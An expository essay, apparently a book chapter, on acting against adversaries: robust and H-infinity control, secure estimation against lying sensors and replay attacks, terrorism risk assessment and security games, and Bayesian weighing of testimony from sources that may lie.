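A controller can limit the harm from a hostile disturbance if it is designed for the worst disturbance of a given strength, and it can recover the true values from lying sensors if enough of the others are accurate. In the simple example below, a controller designed for the worst case performs 24% worse when the disturbances are random. Even if every sensor lies, a controller can detect many of the false readings by adding secret random signals to its commands and checking whether the readings respond.

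False readings matter more in control than in forecasting, because a controller acts on them. Someone who falsifies a thermometer's readings can make a controller overheat a tank without touching the heater.

### Control against random disturbances

Suppose a controller has to keep a well-insulated tank at a target temperature. Each minute, random disturbances change the temperature by an amount with a standard deviation of 1 degree. These changes accumulate, so after 100 minutes an uncontrolled tank would typically be 10 degrees off target. The controller prevents this through *feedback*, measuring the temperature every minute and heating or cooling the tank to correct part of any deviation.

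The thermometer has random errors too, also with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The *Kalman filter*, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, combines each reading with a prediction:

1. Add the effect of the last command to the last estimate, to predict the temperature.
2. Subtract this prediction from the new reading.
3. Move the estimate away from the prediction by a fraction K of the difference.

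The best fraction is K = P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the thermometer's error. In the tank, P settles at 1.62 and R is 1, so K is 0.62. The estimate is then typically wrong by 0.79 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a single reading. Like Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor, the filter minimises the average squared error, and it relies on the disturbances matching the statistics in the model.

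The designer must also decide how strongly to correct. *Linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control is a method for choosing the correction when the system responds in proportion to commands, the penalty grows with the square of each deviation and command, and the noise follows a bell curve. If the penalty each minute is the squared deviation plus the squared command, and the model is right, the controller with the lowest average penalty cancels 62% of the estimated deviation. The tank is then typically 1.3 degrees off target, and the average penalty is 2.24. Bernhardsson and Åström note in *Control System Design* that engineers used LQG for the space programme and for aircraft design, where good models are often available.

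### Doyle's counterexample

A model is never exactly right, so engineers want a *gain margin*, the factor by which an actuator such as a heater can be stronger or weaker than the model assumes before the system becomes unstable. If the controller can measure everything exactly and needs no filter, the standard design keeps the system stable when the actuator has half its assumed strength or any greater strength.

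Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG controllers, which depend on a filter, have no guaranteed stability margin.

His proof was a small unstable system with one actuator and one sensor. Its LQG controller fails if the actuator is stronger than the model assumes by more than a fraction 1/(fd), where

f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here q is the weight the designer puts on deviations, and σ is the strength of the random disturbance. If both are 1, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is about 6% too strong. If both are 10,000, 0.01% is enough. Choosing larger values can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though each of these controllers is optimal for its own model.

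An actuator that is 6% too strong has the same effect as a disturbance equal to 6% of every command. This disturbance changes with the controller's commands, even though no adversary is causing it. The Kalman filter's model doesn't cover it, because the model treats disturbances as noise that is independent of the controller's actions.

Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG controller separately. He also suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise. In his example, if the designer pretends that very strong random disturbances enter through the actuator, the filter gives less weight to its predictions. The system can then remain stable with an actuator six times as strong as the model assumes, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

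### The worst push

*H-infinity control* drops the assumption that disturbances are random. de Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995) describe it as a game in which the controller plays against nature, which can pick the worst possible disturbance. An unlimited disturbance could do unlimited damage, so the designer compares damage with effort. *Regret-optimal measurement-feedback control* (2020) states the aim as finding the controller that minimises

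the maximum, over all disturbances, of (total cost) / (energy of the disturbance),

where the energy is the sum of the squared disturbances, including any errors in the measurements. The opponent may spread a fixed amount of energy over time in any pattern she likes. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, work with a closely related problem in which the disturbance has a fixed energy limit.

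Suppose the tank's controller knows the exact temperature. The table shows how the average cost per minute depends on the disturbance's pattern, for three controllers and three disturbances that each have an average squared size of 1.

| Disturbance | Controller cancels 62% of the deviation | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.62 | 1.71 | 2.00 |
| Always in the same direction | 3.62 | 2.56 | 2.00 |
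| Alternating up and down | 0.72 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

The first controller is the best against random disturbances, and the last is the H-infinity controller. An opponent does the most harm to the first controller by always pushing in the same direction. The tank then settles 1.62 degrees off target, because the controller leaves 38% of each deviation in place and the next push adds to it. The H-infinity controller removes the whole deviation every minute, so each push affects the tank only once and does the same harm whatever the pattern. The minimax estimate of a coin's bias similarly had the same risk for every coin.

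The H-infinity controller cuts the worst-case cost by 45%, but it raises the cost of random disturbances by 24% and almost triples the cost of alternating pushes. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) proves an upper limit on this extra cost. The limit grows with the gap between the disturbance the designer prepared for and the one that occurred.

Other controllers are designed as a compromise between average and worst-case performance. A *regret-optimal* controller minimises the most its loss can exceed that of a controller that knows the disturbance in advance, again relative to the disturbance's energy. In the examples in *Regret-Optimal LQR Control* (2021), such controllers stay close to the best average performance, and their worst case is relatively close to the H-infinity controller's.

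H-infinity control also helps with model errors, because an error can act like a disturbance, such as one equal to 6% of the controller's own commands. A controller that limits the effect of every disturbance also limits the effect of this one, as long as the error is small enough for the limit to apply. The designer doesn't need to know what pattern the error will take.

Assuming that a disturbance has limited energy is reasonable for gusts of wind and enemy pilots, which can exert only limited force, but not for false data, because an attacker who has taken over a thermometer can report a million degrees as easily as 21. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) therefore reject the usual assumptions that disturbances are bounded and that they follow a probability model, and assume only that the attacker controls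 a limited number of sensors or actuators.

### Three thermometers

Suppose the tank has three thermometers whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging them gives the most accurate estimate, with a typical error of 0.58 degrees, compared with 0.67 degrees for the median.

An attacker who controls one of three thermometers can move their average by any amount. For example, a reading 30 degrees too high raises it by 10 degrees. The median stays within the range of the two honest readings, whatever she reports. If she always reports a very high number, the median is the higher honest reading, which is 0.56 degrees too high on average.

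Taking the median of three thermometers gives no protection if an attacker controls two of them and makes them agree, because the accurate one then looks faulty. If the attacker controls all three and adds 5 degrees to each, the readings agree as well as before, so no consistency check can reveal the change.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can do the same to a power grid. A control centre uses many meters to estimate the grid's *state*, a list of quantities such as the voltage angles at its junctions. In a simplified linear model,

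z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is the list of meter errors and H describes how each reading depends on the state. The centre finds the best-fitting state x̂ and raises an alarm if the *residual* z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that x̂ doesn't explain, is too large.

Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by c. If she adds Hc to the readings, the best-fitting state becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

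(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual hasn't changed, so the alarm doesn't go off. In the thermometer example, H is a column of three ones, so Hc adds the same amount to each reading. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that agreed with one another, but Liu, Ning and Reiter point out that these methods still relied on the residual to detect errors.

One quantity in a grid affects only the meters nearby, so the attacker usually has to falsify only those. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, she could usually give one chosen quantity any false value by controlling ten of them. She also needs to know the grid's configuration, which Liu, Ning and Reiter concede is hard to obtain.

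The same equation suggests that the operator can defend the system by protecting a set of meters that together determine the whole state. Any shift the attacker fakes in the state would then change what at least one of these meters should read. The attacker can't falsify that meter's reading to match, so the residual changes. Protecting one thermometer would be enough for the tank, although its random errors could still hide a small shift.

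### How many liars are too many?

To recover the true state, a controller needs enough uncorrupted sensors measuring the right things. Engineers call a system *observable* if its sensors' readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove that, if the uncorrupted sensors are exact, a controller can always recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors.

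Suppose a train has three position sensors and two speed sensors. The change between successive position readings gives the train's speed, but speed readings show only how far it has moved, not where it started. Removing any two sensors leaves at least one position sensor, so the train can tolerate one lying sensor. It can't tolerate two, because removing four sensors may leave only a speed sensor.

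An attacker who controls two of the three position sensors can add 100 metres to both readings. The controller then can't tell whether those two sensors are wrong or the third is, even with the speed readings. With five sensors in total, it can therefore tolerate only one compromised sensor, even though two would still be a minority.

The proof uses the same idea. If two different states could explain the readings, each would require false readings from at most s sensors. Removing all those sensors takes away at most 2s, and the rest would have to read the same in both states. That is impossible if the remaining sensors determine the state. But if only some set of 2s sensors distinguishes two states, the attacker can take over half of the set and make it report the wrong state, much as an attacker can move a codeword halfway to another.

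No system can tolerate falsified readings from half or more of its sensors. The controller must be able to determine the system's state even after losing twice as many sensors as are under attack, and in this case that would leave none. *Secure Estimation based Kalman Filter for Cyber-Physical Systems against Adversarial Attacks* (2015) shows that suitably designed systems can tolerate falsified readings from just under half of their sensors, even if the attacker keeps switching to different ones.

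A designer can sometimes reach this limit by changing the system instead of adding sensors. If a spring pulled the train towards a fixed point, the train's acceleration would depend on its position. Any one of the five sensors would then be enough to determine the whole state, and the controller could cope with two lying sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi show that feedback can have the same effect as the spring. They also show that a controller with a reliable estimate of the state can use an ordinary control rule.

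Identifying the lying sensors can take a lot of computing. If 10 of 100 sensors give false readings, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of 10 to consider. Shoukry and Tabuada avoid checking each set by improving an estimate of the system's state and the false readings step by step. In their simulations, this took about a tenth as long as earlier methods.

### Secret signals against replayed readings

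An attacker who controls all the sensors can replay old readings. The Stuxnet worm did this while damaging centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016), it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack.

Replayed readings are convincing because they were once genuine. In the tank, the Kalman filter's predictions differ from the replayed readings at first, but each reading pulls the estimate towards the recording, and after two readings only 2% of the initial mismatch remains. From then on, the prediction errors look normal, whatever is happening to the tank.

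*Watermarking* exposes the replay. Each minute, the controller adds a small, secret random amount to its command, and the filter includes this amount in its prediction. Genuine readings respond to the amount, so the prediction errors are unrelated to it. Replayed readings don't respond, so the prediction tends to be too high whenever the amount was positive. The controller can test for this by multiplying each secret amount by the next prediction error and adding up the results.

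The extra commands also disturb the tank. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, give a formula for the added cost, which is proportional to the variance of the watermark. For the tank, the added cost is 2.62 times the variance, and the usual cost is 2.24. The table compares the added cost with the number of readings a replay would typically need to push the test three standard deviations from its normal value.

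| Variance of the watermark | Increase in average cost | Readings needed to expose a replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 236 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 47 |
| 1 | 117% | 24 |

Halving the detection time doubles the extra cost. The controller pays this cost all the time, including the years when nobody attacks.

Liu, Mo and Johansson also describe a watermark that doesn't affect control in normal operation. Each sensor scrambles its readings before sending them, and the controller unscrambles them. This helps only if the attacker interferes after the scrambling.

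A more capable attacker could simulate a healthy tank and report its temperatures. To do so she would have to know the commands, but a watermark adds a secret random signal to each one. Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that, under certain conditions, even if all the sensors are malicious and collude, any distortion they can add undetected has an average power of zero. The controller is protected because the attacker doesn't know the random signal, just as the guesser was protected by tossing a fresh coin for every call.

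Those conditions exclude some simple lies. If the attacker adds 5 degrees to every genuine reading from the insulated tank, the readings still respond correctly to the secret signals. Only the first jump could reveal the lie, and she could avoid it by adding the 5 degrees gradually. The lie would be harder to hide with a tank that loses heat to the room. Because the tank would be 5 degrees cooler than she reported, it would lose heat more slowly than the controller expected, and the readings would tend to be higher than the controller predicted.

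Liu, Mo and Johansson report that the early watermarking schemes also fail against attackers who exploit both knowledge of the physical system and access to its network. Most of the theory concerns linear systems, but *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear ones.

### Learning while in control

An H-infinity controller is designed for the worst disturbance and keeps the same rule even if the disturbances turn out to be mild. *Online nonstochastic control* tries to learn which rule suits the disturbances that occur, without assuming that they are random. It aims for low regret compared with the best rule in some class.

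In the tank example, a learner could begin with the three controllers in the earlier table. Given a model of how the heater works and exact temperature measurements, it can subtract the effect of its own command from each change in temperature to find the disturbance. It can then calculate the total penalty each controller would have incurred, including the two it didn't use, and favour the one with the lowest total.

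Switching controllers requires an extra correction, unlike switching calls in the coin game. Suppose the disturbance heats the tank by 1 degree every minute. The controller that cancels 62% of the deviation holds the tank at 1.62 degrees above target, and the one that cancels 100% holds it at 1 degree above. A learner that switches from the first to the second has to correct an extra 0.62 degrees to reach the temperature the second would have held.

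*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (2026) builds a general method on such corrections. The learner works out the path that each rule would have produced, picks one of these paths or averages them, and steers the system towards the result. Its losses include the steering needed whenever the chosen path changes. With N rules and T rounds, the regret is at most proportional to √(T log N), provided the paths stay within a fixed distance of one another and the losses from steering are limited. Exponential weights has the same growth in the coin game, even though each action here affects later rounds. The method also covers a large family of rules that set each command from past disturbances. For these rules, the regret grows as √(T log T), and no method can achieve slower growth in T.

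Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues (2026), in *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control*, keep each rule for a batch of rounds, which limits the harm from switching rules and keeps the system stable. Earlier methods of this type were measured against the best state that a constant command could maintain. Even against the harder standard of the states that a feedback rule could maintain, the regret of their method grows only as √T.

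All these results assume that the controller has an accurate model of how the system responds to commands. If it doesn't, an opponent can make it misjudge the effect of its commands. Suppose the tank's controller tests a cooler of unknown strength while an opponent secretly heats the tank enough to cancel half the cooling. The controller estimates that the cooler has half its true strength and doubles its commands. If the opponent then stops and the tank is 5 degrees above target, the controller cools it to 5 degrees below. If the controller has misjudged its heater in the same way, its next correction brings the tank back to 5 degrees above.

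*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) studies hostile disturbances in a system with one unknown response of this kind. It cites a 2021 proof by Chen and Hazan that, for unknown systems in general, the unavoidable regret can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. It also argues that low regret is not enough to prove the worst-case guarantee such a controller needs. A regret of 1,000 over a million minutes averages 0.001 a minute, but it allows one minute in which the tank is 31 degrees off target, which would destroy a tank that bursts at 30.

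## How should a defender assess risk when the attacker chooses the target?

A defender should work out which target the attacker would choose under each possible defence, then pick the defence that leaves the smallest loss. Engineers assessing accident risk can give each site a fixed probability of an accident, but a defender who does the same for attacks may protect the wrong place. A defender who can't predict the attacker's choice can still limit the loss by making sure no target is much more tempting than the rest.

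### One guard and two sites

Suppose a defender has two sites, worth 90 and 30, and one guard. One strike will come, and it will destroy the site it hits unless the guard is there.

If the strike is an accident that is equally likely at either site, the guard should always stand at the large one. The defender then loses 30 half the time, or 15 on average. But an attacker who knows this plan will always hit the small site, so the defender will lose 30 every time.

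The defender can do better against the attacker with a mixed strategy, choosing at random which site to guard. If he guards the large site with probability p, she can expect to destroy 90(1 − p) by striking there and 30p by striking the small site. These are equal at p = 0.75, so his expected loss is 22.5 whichever site she picks.

| Guard's time at the large site | Average loss to accidents | Average loss to an attacker who knows the plan |
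|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 30 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 30 | 45 |

Preparing for an accident when the threat is an attacker adds 7.5 to the loss, and so does the opposite mistake. The defender should therefore use the 75% plan if he thinks an attacker is more likely than an accident, and otherwise keep the guard at the large site. A guard who chooses his post by tossing a fair coin is unpredictable, but he leaves the large site exposed far too often, as the bottom row shows.

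The 75% plan also assumes that the attacker knows the probabilities but can't see where the guard is today. If she can see the guard, she will strike the unguarded site, so the defender's best option is to keep the guard at the large site and lose 30.

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found a similar contrast in a model in which each unit of protection has a constant effect. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they do the most good, while the best policy against an attacker spreads them to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

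In the two-site example, the large site has 75% of the total value, so sharing the guard's time in proportion to value happens to be the best plan against the attacker. With a third site worth 10, it no longer is. Proportional sharing would then put the guard at the largest site 69% of the time, and the attacker could expect to destroy 27.7 by striking there. If the guard ignored the new site and kept to the 75% plan, the attacker could expect to destroy only 22.5. The proportional plan is also worse against accidents, with an average loss of 20 instead of 18.3.

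The conflict between planning for accidents and planning for an attacker can disappear if protection has diminishing returns. Suppose the defender spends money instead of posting a guard, and each extra million spent on a site halves the chance that a strike there succeeds. The next sum he spends removes the same share of the remaining loss at any site, so it does the most good where that loss is largest, which is also where an attacker would strike. If accidents are equally likely everywhere, a planner who fears accidents and one who fears an attacker will spend the money in the same way.

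In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) used protection of this kind in a model of 47 American urban areas sharing a budget of $675 million. They compared a government that wrongly believes terrorists respond to its defences with one that wrongly believes they don't. Planning for terrorists who respond was generally better, even when the chance that they don't was well above one half. With the single guard, the break-even point was exactly one half. However, they assume the government knows which cities terrorists who don't respond are likely to hit.

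### Probabilistic risk assessment

The standard way to assess the risk of accidents is *probabilistic risk assessment*. An engineer draws an event tree, which branches at each point where something may go right or wrong, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. If a pump fails once in 100 years, its backup fails to start one time in 50, and the operators miss the warning one time in 10, all three will happen together about once in 50,000 years. That figure doesn't apply to sabotage, because a saboteur can disable the pump, the backup and the alarm together.

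Woo, writing in the journal *PRISM*, describes how these methods spread from the nuclear industry after the 1970s to chemical plants, oil, gas and transport, and then to insurers. For terrorism, analysts commonly use the formula

risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds × consequence.

The US Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, in 2006, used event trees to rank 28 biological agents. Dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose each target, choose each agent and manage to acquire it. The department then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In 2008 the council's committee recommended against basing decisions on the assessment until the department corrected its faults.

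The committee's main objection was that the probability of an attacker's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also noted that a first attack would change all the assumptions, so the old assessment would not apply to a second.

Five members of the committee explained the objection to a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined experts using the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have multiplied a small probability that al-Qaeda would choose the World Trade Center by a small probability that it would use planes, and concluded that the risk was insignificant.

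This argument is weaker than it looks, because a low figure for one scenario can be correct when there are many other scenarios whose risks add up. The more serious fault is keeping the probabilities fixed when the defence changes. Suppose neither of two sites has a guard, and an expert correctly says that the attacker is certain to strike the large one. If the defender sends his guard there and keeps the expert's figure, he will calculate that his risk is zero. But the attacker will move to the small site, and the defender will lose 30.

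The review offered several ways to calculate the attacker's choice. One of them, which the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes, has three stages. The defender invests in defences d, the attacker sees them and picks attack a, and the defender responds with measures m. He looks for

min over d of max over a of min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)].

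The order matters because the defender can give people an anthrax vaccine after an attack only if he bought it beforehand. The chapter calls this approach very conservative, since the defender prepares for the worst attack the enemy has the resources to carry out. If the enemy has some other aim, the damage will be no greater than he calculated. The chapter also recommends *red teaming*, in which people play the part of the terrorists. This can reveal weaknesses the defender has overlooked, but it doesn't directly show him how to divide his budget.

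### Should an attack have a probability?

Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended probabilistic risk assessment in 2010. They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows, and that terrorist attacks and earthquakes do not differ fundamentally in this respect. A defender can be uncertain about either, and expected damage is a useful first measure of both.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker may act on the assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. A terrorist who sees the list may avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they would probably fail. She chooses the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because she saw it. A terrorist who is unsure of her own judgement may instead choose whatever the experts put at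 the top. A list in random order would then be just as accurate, because she would still choose the top entry.

Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still know something the defender doesn't. In Brown and Cox's main example, a terrorist can attack in one of two ways, A or B, and wants only to succeed. Everyone knows at the start that A has a 30% chance of succeeding and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one kind of attack, or to 200,000 for both.

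Preparing only for B because it looks twice as promising as A leaves the defender exposed to A if the terrorist can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, and she would then try A. Brown and Cox calculate that preparing for B alone would save 540,000 lives on average, and preparing for both would save 576,000. The table extends their example to the expected deaths that remain.

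| What the terrorist can find out beforehand | Prepare only for B | Prepare for both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

(In the last row, she chooses A if both would work.)

A defender who doesn't know which row he is in can't give A and B a single reliable probability. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what he knows and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. Here he should prepare for both, which would lead to at most 60,000 more deaths than the alternative and could prevent 198,000.

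Before any defence, the terrorist has a 72% chance of success if she can investigate both options and only a 60% chance if she can investigate neither. It therefore doesn't follow that the defender's risk is lowest when she can investigate both. They suggest this because she will call off the attack if neither option would work, which has a 28% chance of happening. But she kills more people even though she makes fewer attempts, so giving her better information would be a mistake in this case.

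Brown and Cox also show how records of past attacks can mislead. In an invented example, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so a defender would probably strengthen his defences against A. But elite terrorists had carried out most of the type A attacks, and B was more successful for both elite and ordinary terrorists. Elite terrorists succeeded in 91% of their B attacks and 50% of their A attacks, and ordinary terrorists in 10% and 5%. If the new defences push both groups towards B, each will succeed about twice as often as it did with A. The 91% comes from only 11 attacks, and Brown and Cox don't explain why elite terrorists so rarely used the method that worked better for them.

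The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ezell and his colleagues are right that a defender can assign a probability to an attack, as long as he assigns a new one for each defence he considers and allows for what the attacker may learn. But to do that he needs a model of how the attacker decides, which is what the council had asked for.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender commits to a policy, such as guarding the large site 75% of the time, and the attacker observes it before choosing a target. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm moves first.

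Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program based on such games, in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains that ARMOR randomises where the police set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals they patrol with dogs. The game is *Bayesian*, meaning that it assigns probabilities to several types of attacker with different aims. According to Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), the airport's experts supply the security information, and the police can adjust the schedule if they have new intelligence or practical constraints. If they always make the same adjustments, however, the schedule may become predictable again.

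A designer can test such a program by calculating how well its schedules would do against the attackers in the model. In the two-site example, the 75% plan would do better than the coin toss, by 22.5 to 45. This test shows that the program has solved the game correctly, but not that real attackers value the targets as the police think they do, or that the patrols deter anyone.

Experience at the airport can't settle this quickly either, because serious attacks are rare. Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 50 years with ordinary patrols, and a better schedule halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 82% with the old patrols and 90% with the new ones, so a quiet decade would be very weak evidence of which is better.

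### An attacker with other aims

Under the 75% plan, the defender loses 22.5 on average whichever site the attacker chooses, so this doesn't depend on whether she acts rationally or wants what he thinks she wants. But if he knows what she wants, he can do much better.

Suppose the attacker values the small site, a monument, at 90 and the large site at only 30. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) studies this kind of problem, in which the attacker observes the defences but the defender doesn't know her preferences. If he knew them, he could guard the monument slightly less than 75% of the time. She would still strike it, and he would lose only about 7.5 on average.

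If he is wrong, and she shares his values, she will strike the large site and he will lose 67.5. The gamble is worthwhile only if he is more than 75% sure that she prefers the monument. It is also risky if she is careless, because he has deliberately made the monument only slightly more attractive to her than the large site. If she can't tell which is better and picks at random, he will lose 37.5 on average. Guarding the monument only 60% of the time would make it twice as attractive to her as the large site, but would raise his loss from an attack on the monument from 7.5 to 12. That is a reasonable trade if she is prone to mistakes.

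The attacker's attitude to risk matters too. Under the 75% plan, she has a 25% chance of destroying 90 at the large site and a 75% chance of destroying 30 at the small one. An attacker who likes risk would choose the large site. If she judged each outcome by the square of the damage, the defender could guard the large site almost 90% of the time and she would still strike it, so he would lose only about 9 on average. *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* (Zhang, Zhuang and Jose, 2017) likewise finds that allowing for the attacker's attitude to risk significantly reduces expected damage, especially if she likes risk. But if the defender is wrong about her attitude and she cares only about average damage, she will strike the small site, and he will lose about 27 on average.

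### Adversarial risk analysis

In 2009, the statisticians David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks, who had served on the council's committee, proposed a different approach called *adversarial risk analysis*. The defender assigns probabilities to everything he doesn't know about the attacker, including her aims, beliefs and way of reasoning. He then works out her best choice for each combination of these. This gives him the probability of each attack under each defence, and he picks the defence with the lowest expected loss.

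Suppose the attacker can't observe the guard or learn the defender's plan. She might strike the large site because it is worth more. She might expect the guard to be there and strike the small one instead. Or she might think the defender has foreseen this and moved the guard, and so go back to the large site. If the defender gives these lines of thought probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, the chance of a strike on the small site is 40%. He should then keep the guard at the large site all the time, for an expected loss of 12. He should guard the small site only if he is more than 75% sure that she will strike it.

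An expected loss of 12 is much better than the 22.5 that the mixed strategy guarantees, but the defender loses 30 if the attacker does expect the guard to be at the large site. He must also decide how many rounds of "she thinks that I think" to include, and there is no natural place to stop.

Adversarial risk analysis is only as good as the defender's judgement of how the attacker reasons. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as evidence that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants no better than random guessing would. If so, a defender should hesitate to give up much protection for a better expected result. The method is most useful when the defender has good intelligence about a particular attacker who can't watch the defences. A security game suits a daily patrol, because anyone who watches for long enough can learn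 its habits.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

Safety engineers and security engineers have developed different methods because the first group protects systems from accidents and the second from attackers. "Programming Satan's Computer", a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, described this difference by looking at the short exchanges of messages that computers use to check each other's identity. Such an exchange may have only a handful of steps, yet researchers kept finding flaws in well-known ones years after publication, because an opponent could alter the messages at will. Anderson and Needham compared designing one to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

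In his foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Schneier contrasts this with "Murphy's computer", where a program has to work despite random errors and mistakes.

A checksum can detect random errors in a message but can't stop a deliberate attacker. The sender calculates a 32-bit number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If noise scrambles the message completely, the numbers will match only about once in four billion cases. But an attacker who changes the message can calculate the right checksum for her version, so the receiver will accept it every time. A tag calculated with a secret key, like the one used with list decoding, would stop her.

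The car industry's standards reflect the same division. ISO 26262, which covers safety, rates a hazard partly by how often drivers are in a situation where a fault would be dangerous. ISO/SAE 21434, which covers security, rates an attack by how feasible it is, given the time, skill and equipment it would take. This avoids guessing how often someone will attack, but the feasibility rating can change suddenly if someone publishes an easy method.

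Engineers have to consider accidents and attacks together when a precaution against one affects the other. After the attacks of 2001, airliners received reinforced cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. A pilot might collapse while alone inside, so on many aircraft the crew could open the door from the cabin with an emergency code. A hijacker might force the crew to reveal the code, so the pilot inside could override it. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used this override to keep the captain out, then deliberately crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. The designers had planned for a pilot falling ill and for a hijacker in the cabin, but not for an attack by a pilot. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times.

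## How should one weigh a report from a source that may lie?

One should ask how likely the report would be if the claim were true, if the source were mistaken, and if the source were lying, then weight each answer by how plausible that explanation was beforehand. When a claim is very improbable, even a small chance of fraud can outweigh a lot of impressive data. But suspicion is also risky, because an analyst who expects lies tends to reject whatever doesn't fit his existing beliefs, and a good deceiver builds her story on those beliefs.

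### A witness with money at stake

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace discussed lying witnesses in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814). In one example, someone draws a ticket from an urn holding 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten says it was number 79.

The chance that 79 came up and the witness truthfully said so is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9/10,000. For the report to be a lie, another number must have come up (999/1,000), the witness must have lied (1/10), and he must have picked 79 from the 999 false numbers (1/999). Multiplying these gives 1/10,000. The report is therefore 90% likely to be true, even though 79 had one chance in 1,000 of coming up.

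If the witness has bet on 79 and names it in one of every nine lies, the chance of a false report of 79 rises to 111/10,000, and the probability that 79 really came up falls to 9/120, or 7.5%. He lies no more often than before, but his lies now favour one number. An honest witness who sometimes misreads tickets at random is more like the liar with no bet, because his errors are spread over all the numbers.

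Laplace also considered an urn with 999 black balls and one white one. If the same witness says that the white ball came up, the probability that he is right is 9/1,008, or about 0.9%. The white ball was as likely to come up as ticket 79, but a false report about a black ball has to be "white", whereas a false report about a ticket could name any of 999 numbers. An improbable claim deserves extra doubt when errors or lies would often produce that same claim.

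### Telepathy or fraud

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes applied this reasoning to telepathy in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman had reported in 1954 that a woman named Gloria Stewart guessed which of five cards another person had in mind, and was right 9,410 times in 37,100. Random guessing would typically give about 7,420 correct answers, give or take 77. The chance of doing so well by luck is less than one in 10¹³⁰.

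Jaynes accepted that luck couldn't explain Stewart's results, but he still didn't believe in telepathy. The experimenters might have made recording errors, Stewart might have picked up unintended cues, or somebody might have cheated. Before seeing the results, he would have considered each of these more plausible than telepathy.

Suppose a reader gives telepathy a prior probability of one in a million and assumes that it would certainly produce such data. He gives fraud a prior of one in 1,000 and thinks that it would produce them one time in ten. The two explanations then compare as follows:

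- telepathy: 1/1,000,000 × 1 = 1/1,000,000
- fraud: 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

Fraud is 100 times more likely than telepathy. If no other explanation is left, the data have raised the probability of fraud from 0.1% to 99%, and the probability of telepathy from one in a million to 1%. A reader who initially gave telepathy a probability of one in 100 would find telepathy 100 times more likely than fraud. The same data can therefore make two reasonable people disagree more, if they start with different opinions of telepathy.

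Jaynes pointed out that the more thoroughly a sensational result rules out luck, the more it can convince a sceptic that someone has cheated. In this case the sceptics had good reason for suspicion. In 1978 the researcher Betty Markwick found strong evidence that Soal had altered his records of similar experiments with another subject, though this doesn't prove that he altered Stewart's.

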